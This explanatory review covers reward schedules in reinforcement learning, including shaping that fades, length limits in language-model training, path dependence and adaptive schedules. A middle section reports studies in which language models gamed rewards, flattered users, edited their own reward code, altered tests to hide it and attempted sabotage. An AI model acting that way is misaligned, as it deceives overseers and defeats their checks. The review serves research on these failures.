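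A designer could instead freeze the potential for long periods and empty the buffer at each change. This comes close to meeting all three requirements within a period, but it discards experience that the buffer is meant to reuse. Changing the potential very slowly keeps all the errors small, but the schedule then can't react quickly. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which of these drawbacks matters most in practice.

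If a schedule ends on the task reward, the conflict is temporary. Once the shaping weight is zero, the program can relabel every stored step with the task reward alone, and the reward in the target stops changing. Learners that discard their experience after each update don't have the storage problem, but a changing reward can still leave their critics out of date.

### Rescaled rewards

Many programs divide the reward by its running standard deviation to keep updates a reasonable size. Bahrpeyma warns that doing this to the combined task and shaping reward changes the relative weight of the two.

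The effect can be large. Suppose the shaping reward has a standard deviation of 5 per step, and the agent earns a task reward of 1 on one step in 100. With both rewards present, a success counts as about 0.2 after scaling. Without shaping, the same success counts as about 10, because the task reward alone has a standard deviation of about 0.1.

If the program measures the standard deviation over recent steps only, the scaled reward for a success becomes 50 times larger soon after the switch, and the critic's estimates are then far too small. If it measures over the whole of training, the scaled reward stays tiny for a long time, doubling only when training has run four times as long as it had at the switch. Both problems fade, but in the second case training may end first. Normalising the two rewards separately, which Bahrpeyma suggests considering, avoids both problems.

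Normalising within a group of attempts, as GRPO does, can defeat annealing altogether. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, and one of them earns a shaping reward of w. If the program adds up the rewards and then normalises the sum, that attempt's advantage is

(w − w/8) ÷ 0.354w ≈ 2.5

The w cancels, so the push towards the shaped behaviour is as strong at w = 0.005 as at w = 0.5. It vanishes only when w reaches zero or gets so small that the program's rounding safeguards take over. On tasks that the model can't yet do, the shaping therefore stops abruptly even if the designer meant to fade it out gradually. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in their video-editing experiment by normalising the two rewards separately and applying the weight afterwards.

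### Networks that become slow to learn

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn. In 2022 Nikishin and colleagues described a primacy bias in deep reinforcement learning, a tendency to overfit early experience and learn less from later experience. In their most extreme test, they updated an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience and then let it train normally. It had still not recovered after nearly a million further steps. Periodically resetting the network's last layers while keeping the replay buffer helped agents in ordinary training.

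In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported a slower decline, which they called loss of plasticity. They trained networks on a long series of tasks that each required telling two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. More training of the same kind made things worse, but continually reinitialising a few little-used units kept the networks able to learn.

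Neither experiment tested a reward schedule. Most schedules change the reward only a few times, not 2,000, and successive rewards usually overlap. In 2024 experiments by Freitag and colleagues, the trained network was an advantage at the switch.

Later work on language models gives mixed evidence. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning improved the raw model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, by nearly 40%. It added only 5% when the model had already learned to imitate long worked solutions, and in that case progress stalled early or even reversed. The researchers suspect that heavy imitation training had left the model less able to explore other ways of reasoning.

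But that version already scored about 79% before reinforcement learning, so it also had less room to improve. Imitation training doesn't by itself stop a model from learning. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) started from a smaller model that had also learned from long worked solutions, and reinforcement learning raised its score from 62.0% to 72.6% on the same competition and from 48.4% to 64.8% on the 2025 edition.

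A simpler cause of slow learning is that the model's attempts become too similar. Reinforcement learning makes successful patterns more likely, and when all attempts at a problem are alike, it has nothing to compare. In *POLARIS*, An, Xie and colleagues respond by making the model's word choices more random at each new stage. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a similar adjustment, made whenever the average reward levels off. The new setting is the most randomness that lowers performance by no more than 1%. Lack of variety matters for reward schedules too, because an agent that always does the same thing will never discover the behavior that a new reward favors.

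### Short answers that stayed short

The best evidence of lasting damage comes from language models trained with a limit on answer length. Models that reason at length are expensive to train, so developers often start with a low limit and raise it in stages. An answer that hits the limit is cut off before it reaches a result and usually scores zero, so raising the limit also changes which answers are rewarded.

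The limit therefore changes the reward. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows that, for each problem, the expected reward equals

share of answers within the limit × accuracy of those answers

so a model can raise its reward by reasoning better or just by writing less. Suppose a careful answer takes 10,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while a quick one takes 5,000 and is right 60% of the time. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, the careful answer earns nothing and the quick one earns 0.6 on average. At 16,000, the careful answer is better. In terms of the general formula, the low limit adds a shaping reward of −1 to every correct answer that is too long, and raising the limit takes it away. (The match isn't perfect, because the limit also stops the model from practising the later parts of long answers.)

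In the Skywork experiments, a model first raised its score the easier way, mainly by writing shorter answers. At the start of training, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40% of its answers. Over the first 100 updates the overall score rose, but accuracy on the answers that fitted within the limit fell sharply.

*GLM-4.5* reports that training in stages with lower output limits can do permanent harm. Imitation training had already taught the model to write answers of 64,000 tokens. The stages with lower limits made it "unlearn" this and its performance dropped, and a final stage at 64,000 tokens did not fully restore it. Training at 64,000 throughout gave better results. The report calls the drop irreversible, but no finite training run can establish that, and its curves come from a smaller experimental model.

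Cheng and colleagues independently found the same thing. Their model had learned from answers of up to 32,000 tokens. When they cut the limit to 16,000 and then restored it, the model did not recover even its starting performance, despite prolonged training. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also reports a substantial drop when a small model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens. An and colleagues advise starting at the full length if there is enough computing power.

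Other developers did not have this problem. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, a model whose limit was raised from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens ended up as accurate as one trained at 16,000 throughout, and took about 100 fewer hours to train. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* found that the short stage helped. It lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48.4% to 44.6%, but the next stage raised it to 56.7%, while a model that skipped the short stage levelled off at 51.8%. The score did not have to recover before the limit was raised, since extending the short stage from 1,200 to 2,300 updates led to a slightly lower score after the next stage.

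*MiroMind-M1* (2025) likewise reports much shorter answers with little loss of accuracy. In *R-Horizon* (2025), however, answers grew much longer when the limit rose to 32,000 tokens, but accuracy hardly improved. A model may go back to writing long answers without becoming much more accurate.

One explanation is that a length limit harms only models that already tend to write long answers. This fits *rStar2-Agent* (2025), where a model without prior imitation training on reasoning improved steadily as its limit rose from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens. But the Skywork and AceReason models had also learned from long answers, and they recovered.

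How well the model used its long answers may matter more. The model of Cheng and colleagues started at 79% on AIME 2024, and the AceReason model at 62%. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* suggests that its small model had copied a much larger model's solutions, which were too long and complex for it to use well. If so, shortening its answers would do little harm and might help. The stronger model's extra length probably helped it reach correct answers. None of these reports tests this directly, and the models differ in many other ways.

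By the earlier definitions, this is an inherited failure, because a model held at the low limit would also write short answers. The schedule makes the failure surprising, because the designer expects the ability to return when the limit is restored.

### When slow learning becomes unsafe

Outdated critics, old rewards and bad scaling mostly slow training down. The agent pursues the previous reward for a while longer or learns the new one slowly. In a simulator, this wastes only computing time, but a robot learning in a real garden may do damage in the meantime. The only measured harm from the lasting loss of long answers is lower performance. It would be more serious if a later stage erased caution that the model had learned earlier, but the reports on length limits tested only accuracy and answer length.

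Schedules that add the safety requirement last are more dangerous, and designers have a reason to write them. In Freitag and colleagues' mobile-robot experiments, a collision penalty mainly hindered exploration and didn't improve the final policies, so they left it out. A designer who needs such a penalty might well add it once the robot can reach its goal. If the critic's estimates then stay outdated, the buffer keeps supplying old data, or the network can no longer learn well, the robot will be good at its task but poorly trained to avoid people.

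A proof that the best policy is safe does not prevent this. Bahrpeyma recommends reporting separately whether shaping preserves the intended best policy, whether learning stays stable as the reward changes, and whether the source of the guidance remains accurate in the situations the new policy encounters. Potential-based shaping guarantees only the first. When a penalty is added late in training, the designer should also count collisions directly, because a robot that has become very good at reaching its goal can earn a high total reward while still hitting people on the way.

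## What an early reward leaves behind after it is removed

The problems caused by switching rewards mostly fade as critics adapt to the new reward and replay buffers fill with new experience. A policy can keep habits from an early reward for much longer if training on the final reward creates no pressure to change them. The final policy then depends on the order of training as well as on the final reward, an effect called path dependence.

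### What a later reward can change

Training changes a habit only if the habit affects the return. Suppose a shaping reward for holding the block has taught the robot arm to clutch the block instead of putting it down, to squeeze far harder than necessary, and to grab at anything that moves near the block. The designer then switches to the task reward.

After the early reward is removed, the robot arm stops clutching the block, because it gets no reward if it never lets go. It still squeezes hard, because a gentle grip would get the same reward. It also keeps grabbing if nothing else ever moves near the block in the simulator, because the grabbing then doesn't affect the return. The grabbing becomes a problem only when the arm starts working next to people.

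A sparse reward leaves more of these habits in place than a dense one, because it scores a whole attempt only as a success or failure. So a designer who removes a shaping reward because of its flaws ends up with the kind of reward least able to undo the habits those flaws caused. Schedules that phase in penalties, like the one Freitag and colleagues designed, should leave fewer habits because their final reward measures more than their first one.

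The video-editing model of Zhao and colleagues may be an example, since it kept viewing extra images after its process reward was removed. The outcome reward depended on the finished edit, so extra viewing did not lower the model's reward as long as it submitted its work in time.

Most habits left by an early reward affect the return at least slightly. At a discount factor of 0.99, a route that takes ten extra steps yields about 10% less return, so training favors the shorter route. Whether the learner drops the detour before training ends depends on the size of that difference and on how often it tries other routes.

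### Two ways to succeed

In a 2026 post, Geodesic, an AI safety research group, used a small mathematical model to show how an early advantage can grow. A policy chooses among three actions. A and B both solve the task and earn 1, while C fails and earns 0. Each action has an adjustable number θ, and its probability p is proportional to e^θ (a softmax policy). On average, training changes θ at the rate

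p × (reward − average reward)

A and B earn the same reward, so they beat the average by the same amount, which here equals the probability of failure. The only difference is the factor p. If A is more likely than B, the learner tries it more often and reinforces it more often. The ratio of their probabilities therefore changes according to

rate of change of ln(p_A / p_B) = (p_A − p_B) × p_C

The right-hand side is positive as long as A is ahead and some attempts still fail. The ratio can never fall, and Geodesic proves that it strictly rises.

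Geodesic's post is about the state of a model before reinforcement learning, but the same equations describe a policy that enters its sparse stage with habits from a dense one. Suppose the dense stage leaves the delivery robot with an 80% chance of reaching the door through the flower bed, an 8% chance of reaching it by the garden path and a 12% chance of failing. Both routes earn the full task reward. By the time training has cut failures to 1%, the flower-bed route has risen to 96.2% and the garden path has fallen to 2.8%, so the robot has gone from being 10 times as likely to take the flower-bed route to being 34 times as likely.

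The effect is smaller if the robot already succeeds nearly every time. If failures fall from 2% to 1%, the ratio of the more common route to the less common one rises only from 10 to about 14. With unlimited training, the robot would eventually take only the more common route, but the change slows as failures become rare.

Chance can also give one solution a head start. Geodesic simulated training with small random batches, starting from policies in which A and B were equally likely. Different runs ended up with different mixtures of the two, depending on which action the learner happened to sample first. The mixtures varied more with small batches and large updates. So if a designer finds one robot in the flower bed, they can't conclude that the reward schedule caused this.

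### When the final reward prefers the other way

A mild preference in the final reward will eventually reverse the habit, but the wait can be very long. Suppose the habitual action A earns 0.9, perhaps because it takes ten extra steps, while B earns 1. To keep the calculation simple, let failure be impossible. If p is now the probability of B, the model gives

dp/dt = 0.2 × p² × (1 − p)²

The factor p appears twice because the learner seldom tries a rare action, and because increasing that action's θ barely changes its probability. Solving the equation gives the time until B is as likely as A. One unit of time is an average update at a learning rate of 1, so at a learning rate of 0.01 each figure represents 100 times as many updates.

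| Probability of B when the final reward begins | Time to reach one half if A earns 0.9 | Time to reach one half if A earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 541 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 5,064 | 506 |

The final reward is the same within each column, so the rows differ only in what the earlier stage left behind. If training at the mild preference stopped after 1,000 units, learners that started with B's probability at 0.1 or 0.01 would have switched to B, but a learner that started at 0.001 would have raised it only to about 0.0012. Even with a reward of zero for A, a learner that almost never tries B takes a while to stop choosing A.

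Delay makes this worse. In the delivery example, a designer who adds the mild preference at the start of the sparse stage would wait about 73 units, counting only the two successful routes. If the designer notices the flowers only after failures have dropped to 1%, the wait is about 205 units, because the sparse stage has made the garden path rarer by then.

Random sampling adds to the problem. When B has a probability of 0.001, about 61% of batches of 500 attempts contain no example of B. GRPO's normalisation helps when a group of eight attempts contains one B, because it makes a reward gap of 0.1 count as much as a gap of 1. But fewer than 1% of groups would contain a B.

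Slow correction can also be useful. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work on a task earns 0.8 on average because the model can't solve everything, while a cheat that always works earns 1. If the cheat starts out rare enough, the model first learns to do the work honestly. With enough further training it switches to cheating, because training in this example always ends up favoring the behavior with the highest reward. An early stage that makes honest work the habit can therefore delay the effects of a faulty final reward.

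Geodesic warns that none of this proves what happens in language models. The equations model a single decision with separate parameters for each action, whereas a neural network shares parameters across many situations, so training the robot to avoid flower beds in one garden might change its behaviour in another.

Neural networks can get stuck for long periods even when the reward stays the same. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of attempts and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then learned to head for the top-left corner, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. Performance jumped between these phases and was fairly flat within them, although the reward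 never changed. A learner that keeps an old habit after its reward changes may be stuck in the same way, so it should be compared with a learner whose reward stays constant.

### Habits of reasoning

The model also applies when A and B are different reasons for the same action. Geodesic gives the example of a coding model whose motive is either to help its user or to get a high score. If both motives lead to the same code during training, they earn the same reward, and whichever starts out stronger grows stronger relative to the other.

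Geodesic simulated three patterns of thought: one that usually failed, one that succeeded for good reasons, and one that succeeded in training but would behave badly elsewhere. The training curves were identical whichever of the two successful patterns started ahead, but only the run in which the good pattern started ahead behaved well in new situations. Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), whose work Geodesic describes, found similar dynamics in language models deliberately built with mixed motives. There is still little evidence from models that acquired their motives in ordinary training.

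An older experiment gives some idea of what later training removes. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could earn reward at first by agreeing with users' political views, and later by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model a task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

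Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, and it later tampered with its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model without this curriculum never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the first model to stop gaming the early tasks, by penalising flattery and similar behaviour, made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

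The tampering rate was low, about one attempt in 700, and the researchers had designed the tasks to be easy to game. The tasks also changed along with the rewards, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of changing the reward. In a later study closer to ordinary training, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a model that learned to cheat on Anthropic's real coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

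The later training corrected behaviour mainly in the situations it covered, which is roughly what the robot arm would lead us to expect. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that changing the early stage could prevent the broader misbehaviour. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it did not go on to misbehave in other ways.

### When the past stops mattering

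How long an old reward influences a learner depends heavily on what the learner keeps training on. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, trained small networks to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 60 of the 144 situations, the simulated human reward never favoured the task. A second environment, called the sandbox, rewarded only the task. The networks learned to predict which of the two actions would be rewarded and chose each with its predicted probability. Some trained only on the newest observation, while others also replayed their whole history.

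In one order, the networks had 20,000 rounds of human reward, about 139 per situation, and then 3,000 rounds in the sandbox. The reverse order had 2,000 rounds in the sandbox and then 20,000 rounds of human reward. The results below are for the 60 situations in which the task was never the right choice.

| What the network trained on | Human reward, then sandbox | Sandbox, then human reward |
|---|---|---|
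| Its whole history | Broke the rule about 12% of the time after 21 sandbox rounds per situation | Still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds |
| The newest observation only | Broke the rule more than 97% of the time after 3.5 sandbox rounds per situation | Broke the rule less than 10% of the time within about 30 rounds |

With full replay, the earlier reward continued to affect the network's behavior until the experiment ended, but without replay it soon had almost no effect.

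This looks like strong path dependence, but it is better described as a long memory. The networks with full replay closely followed an idealised learner that just counts how often each action has been the rewarded one. That learner starts with one imaginary observation for each action. After 14 sandbox rounds and 139 human rounds in a situation, it chooses the task with probability

(1 + 14) / (2 + 14 + 139) ≈ 9.7%

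and it would reach the same figure if the rounds came in the opposite order, or thoroughly mixed. The policy depends on the total of past rewards and not on their sequence. The cause is the outdated reward data described earlier, which these networks never discard or relabel. If the designer relabelled the old observations with the new reward, the influence of the past should mostly disappear.

Networks that learned by repeating their own rewarded actions kept following the rule with certainty throughout the sandbox stage if they had full replay. Without replay, they had stopped following it entirely after ten sandbox rounds per situation. The replayed successes probably kept reinforcing the old action, and a network that never tries the task action can't learn that this action is now rewarded.

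Brennan and colleagues also show that a habit can become unreliable long before it reverses. If the counting learner has seen 1,000 rounds in which the rule was right, it takes another 1,000 rounds in a sandbox to make it favour the task, but its first violation is more likely than not within 37 rounds. With 100 copies of the learner acting at once, that falls to about four rounds. A designer who teaches caution first and then switches to a reward for the task alone may see average behaviour that still looks careful while the first accidents are happening.

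The choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) can matter too. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied hysteresis, in which the outcome at a given setting depends on where the system started. They simulated policies that earned reward when their answers agreed with each other. This reward tends to make a policy collapse onto a single answer, while exploration spreads probability back over other answers.

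With plain gradient descent and exact updates, a policy that began with varied answers avoided collapse if the exploration strength was at least 0.024. A policy that had already collapsed recovered only when the strength was at least about 0.038. Between those values, the outcome depended on the starting policy. With normalised rewards and Adam, a widely used optimiser, the two thresholds were 0.01378 and 0.01381, so the starting policy made almost no difference.

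Adam does not always remove the gap. In a different test by Hwang and Hwang, with a small neural network, the closely related optimiser AdamW left a clear one. Varied policies needed a strength of 0.18 to 0.20 to avoid collapse, and collapsed ones needed 0.28 to recover. Both tests changed the amount of exploration, not the form of the reward. They show that this dependence on the past can appear or disappear with details of the algorithm that a designer might not consider part of the schedule.

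*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports something similar for DPO, a method that trains language models directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Its β setting controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting version. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 steps at β = 0.01. Over five pairs of runs, the average logic score was +0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second.

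The paper treats this as lasting damage from the higher setting. But the models that scored worse had also trained for twice as long, which may itself have lowered their scores. A group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the two explanations. Also, β isn't a reward, so the result is at most indirect evidence about reward schedules.

### The case that old habits fade

Some researchers expect the current reward to matter far more than past ones. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes considers a future AI that learns somewhat like a brain. One learning process improves its picture of the world, and another continually adjusts its desires to match the reward. If an activity stops being rewarding, the desire for it fades, much as a person with depression may lose interest in things they used to enjoy. The longer this second process runs, the more closely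 the AI's desires fit the current reward.

On this view, path dependence appears mainly when the updating stops or when the system never meets the situations that would update it. Byrnes avoids cigarettes for this reason, since someone who never smokes never acquires the desire to. But he doesn't think continual updating makes a system safe, because a system whose desires match its reward very closely will also exploit every error in that reward. Stopping the updates early protects against this but makes the system's desires depend on its history.

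Much of the evidence supports Byrnes. In Geodesic's model the action with the highest reward always wins eventually, and the networks without replay in the experiments of Brennan and colleagues lost the results of long training almost at once. But in both cases the new reward clearly distinguished the old behaviour from the new. Under Byrnes's argument, there is no reason for a habit to fade if it earns as much reward as the alternatives, like the robot arm's hard squeeze. Old behaviour can also take longer to fade than the training run lasts. If developers stop training a model before they release it, whatever old behaviour remains at that point stays.

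Animal experiments suggest that a habit that has faded may not be gone. In *Reinforcement of Competing Behavior During Extinction* (1970), Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. They then stopped rewarding that lever and rewarded a different response, and the rats largely stopped pressing the original lever. When the new response stopped earning food too, the rats went back to the old one, an effect psychologists now call resurgence.

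The learner in Geodesic's model couldn't store an old habit without showing it, because it keeps only its current probabilities. A large neural network has far more room to do so. A designer could test for resurgence by making the final task impossible for a while after training and recording what the learner does instead. None of the experiments on reward schedules described so far included this test, so it is unknown whether an agent that can no longer reach its goal would return to the behavior that a long-removed bonus once rewarded.

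### Whose failure it is

Most of these leftover behaviors are inherited failures, meaning that training on one of the schedule's rewards alone would also produce them. An arm trained only on the reward for holding the block would squeeze just as hard. The networks that replayed their whole history reached the same result that training on a constant random mixture of the two environments would have produced, so a mixture of rewards is enough to explain their rule-breaking. It is probably enough to explain the delivery robot's route too.

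The schedule makes such failures harder to notice. With a constant shaping reward, the arm would clutch the block and fail at its task, and the designer would look for the reason. With the schedule, the arm passes the final test but still squeezes hard. The schedule could in principle be responsible for this combination of a working skill and a bad habit, if no constant mixture of rewards taught both in the same amount of training. To show that the order mattered in the curriculum of Denison and colleagues, for example, one would need to compare their model with one trained on all the tasks mixed together from the start.

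Inspecting the arm's final reward would not reveal the squeezing or its cause, because that reward is exactly what the designer wanted. The designer has to list the habits that each earlier reward encouraged, identify those the final reward would not penalise, and measure them directly, for example with a pressure sensor in the gripper. Some of the tests should use situations that training left out, such as a hand reaching for the block.

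### Starting again from scratch

The obvious remedy is to discard the policy and train a new one on the final reward. The clearest evidence for this comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), in which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied training language models in rounds. After each round they replaced the reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, with one trained on newer comparisons. They used simulated preferences, so they could check every policy against the true preferences.

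The reward models improved from round to round, and policies exploited their errors less. Restarting each round from the original model gave robust results but limited how much the policy could improve. Policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover if they had exploited an early reward model too heavily, even though the later reward models were better.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) makes restarting part of its method for fixing rewards. A designer writes a reward, the program trains a policy on it, and a judge compares that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's. The program learns a correction to the reward from these comparisons and repeats the process. The four test tasks were setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, steering self-driving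 cars as they merged onto a motorway, and watering tomatoes in a small grid. The original reward led to bad behaviour in all four. For example, the cars blocked the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway could keep moving fast.

Each round of training started from random weights in the tomato task and from the reference policy in the other three, so no round began with the policy that had learned the bad behaviour. After repairing the rewards, the researchers also trained newly initialised policies on them with different random seeds, and these reached near-optimal performance in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. Longer training improved the pandemic policy further, but the insulin policy eventually got worse when trained for many more steps than the repair process had used.

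The new insulin policies had never trained on the original reward, so they can't have learned a habit from it. The decline must have come from errors that remained in the repaired reward, which longer training gave the policy time to exploit. Restarting removes what a policy learned from earlier rewards, but it doesn't correct errors in the current one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for about as long as the policies used during the repair were trained. They didn't compare restarting with continuing to train the exploitative policy, so their results show that restarting can work but not that it was necessary.

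A learned reward can also depend on the policy it was trained alongside. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite McKinney and colleagues (2023), who found that rewards learned from human feedback during training can fail to train a new policy from scratch. One likely reason is that people gave feedback only on situations the original policy reached. A new policy starts out reaching different situations, where the learned reward may be little better than a guess.

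When a schedule moves from dense to sparse reward, a fresh policy restarted on the task reward alone would learn almost nothing, which is why the designer used a schedule. Restarting with the same schedule would probably bring back the same habits. It could help to restart with a different shaping reward, such as a checkpoint on the garden path, and see whether the unwanted behaviour disappears.

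A less drastic remedy is to make the better action common again and leave the rest of the policy alone. The designer could start some of the delivery robot's attempts on the garden path, or have it imitate a few demonstrations of that route. In the softmax model, raising the probability of the better action from 0.001 to 0.1 cuts the remaining wait from 5,064 units to 66. This works only if the final reward is at least slightly higher for the garden path. If the reward is the same for both routes, the designer has to add a penalty for trampling the flowers.

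## Schedules keyed to success rates, and the incentive to fail

An adaptive schedule lets a designer wait for a slow learner and move on early with a fast one. It also creates a feedback loop between behaviour and reward, which can cause problems even if the learner can't detect it.

Some methods add the success rate to the reward as a bonus, while others use it to decide when to change the reward. Only the second kind can let an agent get more reward by failing.

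### Paying for states that have led to success

Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, build the shaping reward out of success rates. The learner trains on R + λF, where λ is a constant and F is high for states that successful attempts have often passed through. The program works out F in four steps:

1. After each attempt, it labels the attempt a success or a failure and stores a sample of the states visited.
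2. When it trains on a stored step, it estimates how many successful and failed visits that state has had. Joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so it also counts similar states, giving more weight to closer ones.
3. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve whose centre is close to the state's success rate. The curve is wide when there have been few visits and narrow when there have been many.
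4. It rescales that number, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the task reward.

| Successful visits | Failed visits | Average draw | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

Early in training nearly every attempt fails, so familiar states drop towards zero while unvisited ones stay at 0.5, and the bonus encourages exploration. Once some attempts succeed, the bonus starts to steer the agent towards the states that lead to success.

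Ma and colleagues tested the method on 14 tasks with very sparse rewards, including simulated robots and Atari games, with ten runs per setting. It had the highest or joint highest final score on 12 of them, against ten other methods. A simulated ant robot learning to stand scored 94.9, compared with 31.6 for the same underlying algorithm without the bonus. Some of the wins were tiny, such as 93 to 92 on the game Pitfall. Using the plain success rate as the bonus, instead of a random draw, worked less well. Values of λ between 0.4 and 0.8 worked best, and at λ = 1 the noise in the bonus could outweigh the task reward.

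This bonus is not a difference in potential, and its weight never fades, so nothing guarantees that the best policy stays the same. A delivery robot could wait beside the door, where the success rate is high, and collect the bonus at every step. Entering at the last moment would still count as a success, so the bonus would stay high. In most of the 14 tasks the scores are well above 1, which suggests that the agent kept receiving reward after it first succeeded, so stalling would have lost it more reward there.

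The method gives the learner no reason to fail, however. Each failure lowers the bonus in the states it passed through.

### Letting results choose the reward

*Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights of several shaping rewards using the record of the program being trained, the student. A second program, the teacher, picks a weight between 0 and 1 for each shaping reward. The student trains on the task reward plus the weighted shaping rewards, and the teacher then receives the recent history of weights, task rewards and shaping rewards. The teacher is also trained by reinforcement learning, with the student's task reward as its reward, so it learns to choose weights that help the student succeed.

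In a simulated off-road driving task, the student reached its target in 76.7% of trials. Fixed weights designed by experts gave 34.4%, and weights that changed at random gave 12.2%, so changing the weights did not help by itself. In a task of steering through narrow spaces, the gain over the expert weights was only about two points, roughly the size of the variation in the results. On a real model vehicle, the method succeeded in five of five trials and the expert weights in two of five. If the two were equally reliable, a result this favourable to the method would happen about one time in 12.

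In the driving task, the student finished training on a shaped reward, although the name "training wheels" suggests that the extra rewards are eventually removed. The weight on forward progress fell from 0.45 to 0.32. The weight on the penalty for tilting rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and then fell to 0.42, while the weights on speed and on avoiding stalls both rose to 0.65. The experiment did not include a student that trained on those final weights throughout. Weights that move in both directions can also let an agent gain reward from pointless loops, as the example with states A and B showed.

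*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) chooses between whole rewards from a small set of candidates, some written by a language model. At several points in training, it copies the learner, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate, and scores all the copies by the same measure of success. If one candidate wins consistently, *RHYVE* uses that candidate throughout. If one candidate wins early and another wins later, it schedules one switch. If the results are unclear, it doesn't switch.

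The comparisons meant little while the learner was weak, because it rarely reached the states where the rewards differed. The table gives results for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet, each averaged over eight runs.

| How training used the rewards | Best success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward closest to the task throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
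| Easier reward first, then one switch after a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Easier reward first, then one switch after a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Three rules that kept reselecting the reward from recent results | 0.051 to 0.113 | – |

In these tests, all three rules that continually adjusted the reward did worse than never switching it, and a single well-timed switch beat them by a wide margin. The low scores alone don't show why the rules did worse, and results varied a lot between runs. The advantage of the single switch also depended on the task, since all methods reached the top score at balancing a ball and failed at stacking cubes.

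### How a threshold can make training oscillate

Suppose a designer removes the shaping reward whenever the success rate reaches 70% and restores it whenever the rate drops below that. If the learner still depends on the shaping, its success rate falls after the removal, the shaping returns, the rate recovers, and the cycle repeats.

In a simple model, each update moves the success rate a tenth of the way towards 80% while the shaping is on and a tenth of the way towards 50% while it is off. The rule receives each result one update late, and the model has no noise.

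| Rule | Length of the cycle | Range of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 70%, using the latest result | 6 updates | 67% to 72% |
| One threshold at 70%, using the average of five results | 13 updates | 64% to 73% |
| Remove at 70%, restore below 60%, using the latest result | 18 updates | 58% to 72% |
| Remove at 70% for good | No cycle | Falls towards 50% |

With one threshold and no averaging, the shaping is on two thirds of the time and success hovers around 70%. A constant shaping weight of about two thirds would probably have much the same effect, so the stalled success rate is one of the inherited failures. If a designer stops training partway through a cycle, the resulting policy depends on when they stop, as with the figure that alternated between walking and lying down.

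Averaging protects against noise. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, use it in a method for training language models as agents. The method adds guidance from a teacher model, which is not a shaping reward but raises the same question of when to stop. The weight of the guidance is

1 − student's recent success rate ÷ teacher's success rate

and once this reaches zero, the guidance ends for good. The student's rate is an average over the previous five updates, each with 128 attempts.

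Suppose the threshold is 70% and the student's true success rate is 66%. The success rate in a single batch of 128 independent attempts will be 70% or more about 17% of the time, so at least one false alarm in ten updates is about 85% likely. An average over five batches will reach 70% only about 2% of the time, but it lags behind the true rate. In the simple model above, this lag keeps the shaping on for too long and then off for too long, which makes the swings wider.

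Separate thresholds for removal and return make switches less frequent. *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses two thresholds to set the difficulty of simulated traffic, and the level does not change while success is between them. With a shaping reward, two thresholds can end the cycle if the learner's success rate settles between them. If success without shaping levelled off at 62%, a return threshold of 60% would leave the shaping off and the learner stable at 62%. If success keeps falling below the lower threshold, as in the table, the cycle continues with wider swings.

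A one-way schedule cannot oscillate, but it also cannot restore the shaping reward if a lucky batch triggers its removal too early or if the learner needs more help than the designer expected.

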